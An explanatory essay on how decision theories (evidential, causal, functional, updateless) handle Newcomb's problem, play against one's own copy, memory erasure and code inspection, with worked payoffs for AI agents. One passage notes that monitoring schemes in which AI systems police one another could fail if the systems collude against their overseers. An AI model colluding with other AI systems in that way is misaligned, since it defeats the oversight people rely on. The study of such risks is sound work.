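# Copying, memory loss and source-code inspection as tests of decision theories for AI agents

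## How do the rival decision theories differ, and what are the three kinds of case?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have built several rival theories, which give the same answer for most everyday choices. They give different answers in three unusual kinds of case: when a duplicate of the agent faces the same choice, when the agent forgets what it has already done, and when somebody has predicted its choice by studying how it reasons. People rarely face these cases in a clean form, but computer programs can, because an operator can copy a program, wipe its memory or read its code.

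### Expected utility and the word "if"

A decision problem consists of the acts open to the agent, the states the world might be in, and an outcome for every pairing of an act with a state. The agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number that represents how much it wants that outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. A guide to decision theory on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88 (2013), gives the example of a penniless person for whom $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1,000 and $3 million a utility of 1,500. A sure $1 million has an expected utility of 1,000, while an even chance of $3 million or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,500 = 750. This person should therefore take the sure million, even though the gamble pays more dollars on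 average. For simplicity, the cases below count one dollar as one unit of utility.

Under all the rival theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. An act's expected utility depends on how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act, and the theories differ in how they interpret that "if". Ignoring it leads to silly results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he should not study for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely.

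One repair is to use conditional probability, which is the probability of the outcome and the act together divided by the probability of the act. That gives evidential decision theory (EDT), under which the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being performed:

$$EU_{EDT}(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is an act, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *U(o)* is the utility of an outcome and *P* stands for the agent's own probabilities. Causal decision theory (CDT), under which the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, needs a different probability in the same place:

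$$EU_{CDT}(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid do(a))\,U(o)$$

The *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Barnett adopts Pearl's version of CDT in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. To condition on an act, the agent treats the act as news and revises every belief the news bears on, including beliefs about the past. To intervene on an act, the agent sets the act directly, works out its effects, and leaves everything else unchanged.

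Another of the encyclopedia's examples, a coin of unknown bias, shows the difference between conditioning on an event and intervening to produce it. Suppose, for illustration, that the coin lands heads either nine times in ten or one time in ten, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Seeing heads on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the second from 0.5 to 0.82, because the first result is evidence about the bias. Turning the coin heads up by hand leaves the probability at 0.5.

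The choice of formula usually makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that the theories agree whenever an act is correlated with other things only because it causes them, as with the student's studying. The theories start to differ when an act is a sign of something good that it does not help cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of such an act comes from the physicist William Newcomb. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it at a cocktail party. He wrote about it in his dissertation, and his 1969 article "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" made it famous.

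An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box. The contents are now fixed, and the agent knows all of this.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
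|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, that is, the probability that the prediction matches the act, given either act. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes out the evidential sums:

- one box: R × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000, which comes to 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

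At R = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. At R = 0.99, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. If the sure prize were a tenth of the big one instead of a thousandth, the threshold would be 0.55.

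Nothing the agent does can change what is in the opaque box, so the causal calculation requires only the agent's present probability, p, that the box is full.

- one box: p × 1,000,000
- both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000, which comes to p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is. R does not appear in the comparison, so a CDT agent takes both boxes however reliable the predictor is.

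Nozick thought the problem was difficult only if the predictor was very accurate, and presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and EDT still recommends taking one box at 0.6, since the expected payoff is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both. But EDT does require R to be the right number for this particular agent, given everything the agent knows. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If she is one and knows that such students nearly always two-box, she can infer before deciding that the opaque box is empty, and EDT then also recommends taking both.

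The best-known argument for one-boxing is the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" At R = 0.99, one-boxers go home with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. Nobody disputes these figures, and a theory about getting what one wants looks faulty if its followers foreseeably get so much less. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis answered for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had already reserved it for the irrational. James Joyce, another defender of CDT, similarly argues that the agent's real options were some fixed sum N and N + $1,000, which Barnett accepts despite being a one-boxer. But Lewis conceded that one-boxers can consistently reject his answer, and he called the result a standoff. On the one-boxers' conception of rationality, no predictor can openly reward irrationality. If the predictor announced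 that from now on it would reward whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard, making that choice would become good news, so it would no longer be irrational by that standard and the promise would contradict itself.

Two-boxers rely on dominance. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, and the agent is certainly in one column or the other. A friend who could see into the opaque box would urge the agent to take both, whatever the friend saw. But the student who refused to study reasoned in the same way, and dominance is a safe guide only when the state of the world is independent of the act. One-boxers say it is not independent here because one-boxers nearly always find the million, while two-boxers say it is because the act has no effect on the box. One-boxers mean probabilistic independence and two-boxers mean causal independence. This is their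 original disagreement over "if" again, so neither argument should persuade anyone who has not already taken a side on it.

CDT's defenders also have a second case, the smoking lesion problem, in which EDT looks worse. An imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, an EDT agent gives up a pleasure worth $1,000 because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though not smoking doesn't lower her risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares note that refined versions of EDT avoid this result, but the same refinements also make the agent two-box.

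### Acts, policies and the moment of judgement

A causal decision theorist who learns today that she will face the predictor tomorrow has reason to make herself a reliable one-boxer overnight. The predictor has not yet examined her, so she can cause the million to be there by changing her disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, it can be rational under CDT to cultivate that disposition before the prediction, yet irrational to one-box when the time comes to choose.

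An act is one thing done on one occasion. A policy is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every situation the agent may be in. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four deterministic policies. In ordinary life, an agent who picks the best act after each observation behaves as the best policy prescribes. Its behavior can differ from the best policy when someone else responds to the policy itself, including parts the agent may never carry out.

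In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1 million. Before the driver decides, an agent who will pay faces an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990, and an agent who will not pay faces an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Paying is therefore ex ante optimal, meaning that it is best in expectation as judged before the agent enters the situation. Once she is in the city, however, paying loses her $1,000 and gains her nothing. In this case, CDT and EDT both judge the choice from that point, so both refuse to pay.

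Under two newer theories, the agent pays. One is functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that has the best results, counting the effects wherever anything runs or models that procedure. Newcomb's predictor models the procedure, so the agent treats the prediction as depending on its choice. If the predictor's accuracy is R = 0.99, the agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one.

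Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent carries out the policy that looked best before it made any observations. A UDT agent that reaches the city therefore pays, even though it can see that it is already safe.

Barnett proposes keeping the causal formula but intervening on the policy instead of the act, arguing that the kind of agent someone is does cause the prediction.

### A copy, an erased memory, a readable program

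Ordinary decision theory lets an agent treat other agents' choices as independent of its own, so its choice is no evidence about theirs. That assumption fails when the agent faces a copy, meaning a second instance that runs the same decision procedure on the same or nearly the same input. The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who cannot communicate each cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the row player's points first.

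| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 2 points more if the other player cooperates and 1 point more if the other defects, so it dominates. Yet both players get 3 points if they cooperate and only 1 if they defect. When the other player is a copy, the outcomes in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0 become very unlikely, and the agent must decide whether that is a reason to cooperate. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this is Newcomb's problem with the other player's choice in place of the prediction. He allowed the replica to be a pattern of bits in a computer, and thought even a poor replica might predict well enough to raise the same problem.

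Erasing an agent's memory removes perfect recall, the assumption that at each choice the agent remembers what it knew and did before. Suppose a program wins a prize only if it presses the left button in exactly one of two rounds. With its memory intact, it presses left, then right, and always wins. If an operator deletes all trace of the first round before the second begins, the rounds look identical to the program, and any deterministic rule makes it press the same button twice and lose. Its best policy is then to press each button with probability one half in each round, which wins half the time. The program may also have to estimate which round it is in. That estimate is a self-locating belief, a belief about which time, place or instance in a known world is one's own.

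Ordinary decision theory assumes that an agent's deliberation affects the rest of the world only through the act it leads to. This assumption can fail when a predictor has access to the agent's program, because the agent's reasoning is then no longer private. The assumption is fair for human beings, and Neal argues that predicting a person almost perfectly would require simulating that person's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. A program can be much easier to predict, because someone who has its code, its input and any random numbers it uses can run it and see the result. Barnett expects AI systems to be far more likely than people to have copies, and to have source code that others can read and exploit.

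One set-up can involve more than one of these changes. For example, a predictor that runs the agent's program to see what it will do also copies the agent, and the copy may be unable to tell that it is not the original.

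## Why test a theory of rational choice on artificial agents?

Decision theorists usually argue from imagined cases such as Newcomb's problem. A wrong answer in one of these cases counts against a theory, even if nobody will ever face the case. Such an argument works only if the case is possible as described and people can recognise the right answer. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) raise a worry about each condition in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, and suggest that using artificial agents can address the first worry.

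### Two worries about thought experiments

One worry is that the classic cases leave out details. Newcomb's problem, for example, doesn't include an explanation of how the predictor is so accurate, and a case with a gap like that may be incoherent. Another worry is that people's intuitions about what is reasonable in these cases may mislead them, because they have little experience of being copied or accurately predicted.

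When the agent is a program, an author can specify how the predictor works by having it run a second copy of the program. Spelling out the mechanism also shows where a version of the case fails, as the physicist Cavalcanti points out in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009). If the predictor announces its prediction before the program chooses, a very short program can read the announcement and do the opposite, so no announced prediction can be correct. Cavalcanti concludes that Newcomb's problem can exist only if the agent lacks the information behind the prediction.

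Kovarik and colleagues describe a case in enough detail that someone could run it. Alice and Bob would each give generously to a non-profit if the other did too, but each fears that the other will free-ride. Each authorises a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and gives her a program that takes a list of numbers and returns an amount to donate. Cecile runs the two programs together a random number of times, passing the earlier results to each later run, and only the last run moves any money. This procedure is called recursive joint simulation. The programs receive only numbers, so if her computer is secure, neither can tell whether a given run will move money.

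The example works because the programs have little contact with the world. If they had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems for the practice runs. Kovarik and colleagues find it plausible that simulations become sharply harder to build as an agent interacts more with its surroundings. They therefore ask which agents a simulation can fool, rather than whether such simulations are possible in general.

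The second worry remains even when the case is fully specified. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a car whose software activates only when the driver gets into serious trouble, and which keeps no record of earlier activations. Half of all drivers are good and have one such emergency while they own the car, and the other half are bad and have two. When the software activates, how probable is it that the driver is good? An engineer could build this car, and people would still disagree about whether the answer is 1/2 or 1/3.

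Barnett is more hopeful about intuition, and thinks that imagining an AI in the agent's place helps to bring out what people believe about rational behaviour. It may, but the intuitions could be about which program is best to own rather than which choice is rational. Someone who pictures a program in front of the two boxes easily starts asking which program they would like to have.

A theory can also be tested on artificial agents without observing existing systems. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies how learning algorithms behave in such environments. Kovarik and colleagues instead work out what would be true of an artificial agent if it were rational, without predicting that such agents will be. They count anything from a short script to a hypothetical future AI as an agent.

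### How programs entered the debate

Cavalcanti mainly argues that, in certain feasible games, a CDT agent with any doubt about the causal story behind quantum mechanics should bet against the predictions of quantum mechanics. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reject a similar argument by other philosophers because, they say, the experiments in question are not Newcomb problems. Cavalcanti also makes a point about AI that doesn't depend on the physics. He imagines a company deciding whether to build its AI agents on causal or evidential decision theory, and says it should clearly choose the evidential theory if the agents are going to meet predictors who run copies of them.

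Cavalcanti then considers a reply on behalf of CDT. If a program could inspect all the relevant parts of its own algorithm, it would know whatever the predictor knew. Its choice would then give it no further evidence about the box, and EDT and CDT would agree. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. Cavalcanti answers that a program with this self-knowledge could never be in Newcomb's problem, so the knowledge would not help it do better there.

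Conitzer (2019) argues in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that decision theory normally takes for granted who the agent is, what it remembers and how it forms beliefs, whereas the designer of an AI system has to decide these things. If a manufacturer updates the software in all its cars together, using data from all of them, it is unclear whether each car contains its own agent. Economists have paid relatively little attention to players who forget, partly because making human subjects forget something specific is impossible or unethical, but designers of poker programs already make the programs forget on purpose to keep the calculations manageable.

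Conitzer had argued against EDT, but he finds it appealing when two self-driving cars of the same make face a Prisoner's Dilemma on the road. In this case, driving aggressively is defecting and driving defensively is cooperating. Since the other car is running the same algorithm, he thinks there is something right about driving defensively.

Which decision theory people want an AI system to follow is a separate question from how to build a system that follows it, though the two are easy to confuse. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) focuses on the second question. It considers an agent that picks whichever act will earn it the highest score from an overseer. This is a model of reinforcement learning, in which the reward function is the overseer. The overseer needs a way to estimate how good an act was, and the agent needs a way to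 estimate its score, so the system contains two decision theories.

Oesterheld puts this system, an agent scored by an overseer, in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the overseer scores the agent on the money it receives, the agent's own decision theory determines its choice, and a CDT agent takes both boxes. If the overseer never sees the money and uses EDT to score the act alone, then with the usual prizes it awards 900,000 points for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Because the agent's act causes its score, even a CDT agent then takes one box. A designer could therefore install CDT and end up with a system that behaves like an EDT agent.

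Conitzer and Oesterheld's research agenda on cooperation between AI systems covers copying, forgetting and readable code. They point out that different people may send copies of the same agent to act for them. They also describe a way to avoid the puzzles about how an agent should reason when others can read its code. In a program game, the people who write the programs are treated as the players, and ordinary game theory applies to their choice of which program to submit. Conitzer and Oesterheld allow that this may be the right viewpoint, since people do design the agents. But they also want a theory of how the agent itself should reason, because ideally a learning system would discover good strategies on its own.

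### Which act, which policy, which program?

The company, the agent and the players in a program game are answering different questions. One can ask which act is rational for an agent in its present situation, which policy it would be best to have in a given case, or which program a designer should write. Conitzer gives an example in which these questions have different answers, and he attributes it to an e-mail exchange with two defenders of FDT.

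An entity that can predict an agent's behaviour will pay the agent $100 if it expects that the agent would otherwise do something disastrous for everyone. Conitzer treats the disaster as equivalent to losing $1,000 and assumes that the predictor is perfect. If it were instead 99% accurate, it would sometimes fail to pay an agent that would do the damage.

An agent that has already learned that it will get nothing refrains from doing the damage under both CDT and EDT, because the damage costs $1,000 and can no longer bring in the $100.

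Judged in advance, however, the better policy is to do the damage when unpaid. An agent with this policy expects 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = $89. An agent that would never do the damage gets paid only when the predictor makes a mistake, so it expects 0.01 × 100 = $1.

A designer has to consider everything else that might happen to the program. Suppose one encounter in ten is with an ordinary stranger who never pays anybody, and the program can't tell strangers from predictors. The threatening program's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 89 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −$19.90 per encounter, while the harmless program's is $0.90.

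| Question | Does the damage if unpaid | Never does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Which act, once unpaid? | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Which policy, against the predictor? | $89 | $1 |
| Which program, if one encounter in ten is with a stranger? | −$19.90 | $0.90 |

FDT's defenders would not accept the first row as it stands, because an FDT agent generally acts as it would have committed itself to act. On Conitzer's reading, the agent does the damage even if it learns about the game only after the entity has decided not to pay, which he finds unacceptable. But he agrees that whoever designs an algorithm can commit it in advance, and may as well do so whichever decision theory is correct.

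The designer's aims can also differ from the program's. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, mention proposals for keeping AI systems safe by having several of them police one another. These proposals rely on the systems failing to cooperate with each other. If their decision theory lets them avoid mutual defection, they may collude against the people overseeing them. A designer could therefore have good reason to write a program that is worse at achieving its own aims.

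Whether a decision problem is realistic matters more for designing an AI than for assessing a theory of ideal rationality. Barnett says that a designer may dismiss a problem because the AI would never face it in practice, but that a theory of ideal rationality can't use this defence. If no predictor will ever make the $100 offer, the designer can ignore it, but a philosopher who thinks FDT gives the wrong answer still has an objection to FDT. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face such cases frequently. If they are right, designers have more to worry about, but the cases are no stronger as arguments about ideal rationality.

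### Do the winnings of programs show which choice is rational?

Suppose a millionaire pays $1 million to every program whose code contains the word "causal". Programs built on causal decision theory (CDT) would do well, but nobody would count this in CDT's favour, because the programs are paid for what their code contains and can't earn the money by choosing well. A defender of CDT can say the same about Newcomb's predictor, which also favours one kind of program.

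Newcomb's predictor, unlike the eccentric millionaire, responds only to what the program would do when offered the boxes. A programmer can translate the program into another language, swap its EDT for FDT, or replace all its reasoning with a single instruction to take one box, and the program will get the same prize. With the millionaire, deleting one word from a comment costs the program $1 million without changing anything it does. MacDermott and colleagues capture this feature of Newcomb's problem in their diagram, where the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule, the rule that fixes how it acts.

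This suggests checking any such case by replacing the program with another that gives the same output on every input and seeing whether the payoff changes. Some cases about programs fail this check because the payoff does change. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so renaming a variable in the opponent's code could make the program stop cooperating.

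Newcomb's problem passes the test, so the comparison with the millionaire fails. A causal decision theorist can accept that the money depends on what the program would do and still take both boxes, on the grounds that nothing the program does now can change what the predictor found.

Experiments on programs can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about which averages should guide a choice, and experiments would bear out both sets. An experimenter could take 1,000 programs, half written to take one box and half to take both, and a predictor that is right about 99% of each group. Observing their choices would give the familiar averages of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The experimenter could then repeat the trial, but override each program's choice with a coin toss after the predictor has filled the boxes. Half the boxes would be full, so the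 programs forced to take one box would average $500,000 and those forced to take both would average $501,000. MacDermott and colleagues explain that observation alone supplies the probabilities for EDT, while CDT requires a randomised trial that the predictor could not have foreseen.

Cavalcanti's company doesn't settle the question either. A company run by causal decision theorists would also write a one-boxing program, as long as it did so before the prediction. If a theory failed whenever its followers would rather build an agent that follows a different one, EDT would fail too, since an EDT program in the hitchhiker's position would probably be left in the desert. Oesterheld notes that both theories recommend that an agent modify itself to follow a slightly different theory, so someone convinced of either might reasonably put another theory into a machine. Causal decision theorists can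 accept this because they think the best program to write and the rational act to perform are separate matters, but supporters of FDT and UDT think it is a mistake to separate them.

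## What should an agent do when it plays against its own copy?

Suppose an operator starts two instances of one program on separate machines and has them play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The points are the same as before. Each instance gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each instance's only goal is to score points for itself, and each knows that the other is a copy.

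Lewis arrived at a case like this by reducing Newcomb's problem to its essentials. He argued that nobody has to make a prediction. The agent only has to get the million if and only if some process has a result that would support predicting that the agent leaves the thousand behind. The process may run before, during or after the choice. His best example is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of the agent in a replica of its predicament and watches what it does. A copy that faces the same dilemma on another machine is such a replica.

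In a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that if the dilemma has a correct answer, all sufficiently rational players will find it and so make the same choice. Each should therefore cooperate, because that is the best choice when everyone makes the same one. He used the term superrationality for cooperating because a similar reasoner will probably reach the same choice. The premise that the players reason alike is doubtful for people, but it holds for two instances of one program because they run the same code.

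### Expected payoffs against a copy

Let q be the probability that the copy's choice matches the agent's, given either choice. An EDT agent compares these two sums:

- cooperate: q × 3 + (1 − q) × 0 = 3q
- defect: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

Cooperating comes out ahead when 3q > 5 − 4q, so q has to be above 5/7, or about 0.714.

| Chance of matching (q) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
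| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, both players get $1 million if they cooperate and $1,000 if they defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. An EDT agent then cooperates whenever q is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Even a weak correlation between the choices is enough because moving from joint defection to joint cooperation gains each player $999,000. With the smaller payoffs, that move gains each player only 2 points, while a lone defector gets 5 points more than the other player.

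As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent uses a fixed probability instead of q. Here it is the probability p that the copy will cooperate. The agent's expected score is 3p if it cooperates and 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1 if it defects. Defecting is better by p + 1 points, whatever p is and however accurate the copy is.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected to Lewis's claim that this is Newcomb's problem. He argued that a player who is confident the choices will match no longer treats the lopsided outcomes as possible, so she isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Céspedes defends Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas* (2013). The thresholds also support Lewis's claim, since a player who puts q at 0.8 is confident enough to cooperate under EDT but still gives the lopsided outcomes a combined probability of 0.2.

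### Are the two choices independent?

The best defence of defecting is that no signal passes between the two machines, so neither choice can affect the other and the dominance argument for defecting still applies. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends this view with the example of Twinky and her clone, whom the police are questioning separately. Confessing shortens Twinky's sentence whatever the clone does, so he thinks she should confess. He grants that pairs who stay silent serve one year each, while pairs who confess serve five. Like Lewis on Newcomb's problem, he thinks the situation favours people who choose irrationally.

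Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reject CDT but accept part of its argument for defecting. CDT is right that an engineer who could rewrite one instance between the copying and the game should make it defect, because her edit would not change the other instance. But when an instance reasons its way to defecting, its copy does too, because it is running the same code on the same input.

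Playing against a copy provides the best argument against CDT, and the argument is strongest when the program is deterministic. If both instances have the same code and input and use no random numbers, they can choose differently only if a machine malfunctions. Without a malfunction, one can't defect while the other cooperates, and the possibility of that outcome is what makes defection look attractive. Leslie (1991) imagines having an exact double in the other half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed there, he only needs to throw a stone at one near him. He calls this "quasi-causing" the other bird's death, and says that it guarantees the result as well as real causation would.

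A CDT agent knows that its exact copy will make the same choice it does, but ignores this when it chooses. Suppose it is 99% sure that its copy will defect. It then values cooperating at 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 points, although an instance that cooperated would get 3, because its copy would cooperate too. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same oddity in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. If a CDT agent is asked afterwards what would have happened if it had taken one box, it describes a world in which the predictor made a mistake.

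The mistake can lead an agent to turn down a very good bet. In Death in Damascus, an old story that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt, Death predicts perfectly which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and waits for him there. Suppose survival is worth $1 million to the man, travel is free, and for $1 he can buy a coin whose toss even Death cannot predict. The coin would give him an even chance of living. A CDT agent turns it down. Because it treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, it calculates that one of the cities already offers at least a 50% chance of survival, even though it believes it will die wherever it goes. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists don't accept that CDT gets such cases wrong, and that he knows of no such case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad answer.

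A defender of CDT can also argue that determinism rules out more than the mismatched outcomes. If the program is going to defect, joint cooperation is impossible too, and only joint defection can happen. So anyone who excludes the mismatched outcomes as impossible has to explain why they keep both matching ones. One explanation is that the program doesn't yet know what it will choose but can already rule out a mismatch. That is enough for EDT, because an EDT agent decides based on what it knows, but FDT needs more.

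As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent's choice depends on when it decides. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that can rewrite itself. Before the operator copies it, rewriting itself to cooperate would cause both later instances to cooperate, so with the payoffs above it expects 3 points instead of 1 and makes the change. After the copying, each instance can rewrite only itself, so neither makes the change, although their preferences are the same as before.

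Schwarz would get cooperation by changing what the agent values. If a CDT agent values its copy's points as much as its own, cooperation becomes the dominant act. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields a total of 6 points and defecting yields 5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 2. A designer might be content with this, but it leaves open what a selfish program should do. And if the agent cares equally about every opponent, it will also cooperate with an unrelated program that always defects, and score 0 points itself.

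### How an FDT agent decides

FDT gives a selfish program a reason to cooperate with its copy without treating its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Yudkowsky and Soares keep CDT's method of intervening on a model of the world but change where the agent intervenes. A CDT agent works out what would happen if this machine cooperated, while an FDT agent works out what would happen if the function that this machine is computing returned "cooperate".

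Subjunctive dependence holds between two systems when the same function determines what both of them do. If two people enter 6288 + 1048 into working calculators, both show 7336. Neither calculator affects the other. They agree because they are computing the same sum, and they would agree even if two civilisations that had never met had built them. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes such results as identical for logical rather than causal reasons.

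If someone writes down what a calculator shows, what they write also depends on the sum, so causal dependence is a special case of the relation. A coincidental similarity does not count, because if the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

An FDT agent makes a decision in four steps:

1. It builds a model of its situation that includes a variable for the output of its own decision function on its present input. It doesn't need to know the variable's value.
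2. For each act open to it, it sets the variable to that act.
3. It carries the change through to everything that depends on the variable, such as its own machine, its copies and any accurate prediction of it, and leaves the rest of the model alone.
4. It calculates the expected utility in each case and performs the act with the highest.

Yudkowsky and Soares write this as:

$$FDT(P,G,x)=\underset{a\in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid do(FDT(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

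P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, x for its observations, A for the set of acts available to it and V for the utility of the outcome. "Argmax" picks the act *a* with the highest expected value. The expression with underlined letters is the variable from step 1, which represents the formula's own output inside the model. In the matching formula for CDT, the agent sets its physical act to *a*, rather than this variable.

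Against an exact copy, setting the variable to "cooperate" makes both instances cooperate, for 3 points each, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for 1. The agent therefore cooperates, even though it doesn't care about its copy's score. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. This opponent's act depends on both the agent's function and chance, so with the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 2.4 points on average and defecting 1.8. Against a program that always defects, the FDT agent defects, because the program's act doesn't depend on the agent's function.

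### The smoking lesion

An EDT agent gets the same numbers as an FDT agent in all of these games, without any graph of logical relations. The usual reason for preferring FDT to EDT is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, people with the lesion have a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer and people without it have a 1% chance. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1 million.

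Suppose smoking correlates so strongly with the lesion that an agent should expect a 99% chance of cancer if it smokes and a 1% chance if it refrains. An EDT agent then values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, as in Newcomb's problem, so it refrains. A CDT agent smokes because smoking doesn't cause cancer. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion, unlike Newcomb's predictor, doesn't model the agent's decision function, so changing the function's output doesn't change the probability of cancer.

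Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test in which a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments in advance, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one never to smoke. The agent accepts the first because it causes the predictor to fill the box, but rejects the second because it would not improve the agent's health. The two problems must therefore differ in some way that matters, even though an EDT agent's calculations are the same in both.

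The same difference can arise between programs. Two unrelated programs might run in one server room, where overheating makes each more likely to defect. If one is an EDT agent that can't read the temperature, it treats its own cooperation as a sign that the room is cool and that the other program will cooperate too. An FDT agent doesn't, because the heat affects both programs without either one computing the other's function.

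The smoking lesion is weak evidence against EDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem badly confused. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be a sign of anything. So the problem requires that the agent's statistics come from people who decide in some other way, and that the agent not know this. The agent must also be unsure of its own desires, since otherwise it could already infer from its craving whether it has the lesion. Schwarz notes that the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have defended EDT by arguing that such problems would have to be highly unusual.

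Yudkowsky and Soares offer a clearer case. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice, in which case it needs a $1,000 medical check. If an EDT agent is convinced that it nearly always takes the $1, it would treat taking the $100 as evidence that a ray had reversed its choice, and would expect a net loss of $900. So it takes the $1, and its conviction turns out to be correct. CDT and FDT agents take the $100.

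### Supposing that a program returns something else

If a deterministic program defects on a certain input, it is logically impossible for it to cooperate on that input, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal anything other than 7336. An FDT agent still has to work out what would follow from each output it considers for its own function, even though all but one of those outputs are logically impossible.

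Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and call that the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They regard the problem as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though it may be true, in which case it could not have been false. An FDT agent also has to answer only a narrow range of such questions, mostly about what its copies and predictors would do.

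Schwarz doubts that this is enough. When mathematicians suppose something false in a proof by contradiction, they accept everything that follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On that reading, if the program returned "defect", its copy would defect, but it is equally true that if the program returned "defect", its copy would cooperate. He adds that an agent can't assign coherent probabilities under such a supposition, because it would remain certain of basic arithmetic while accepting something that arithmetic rules out.

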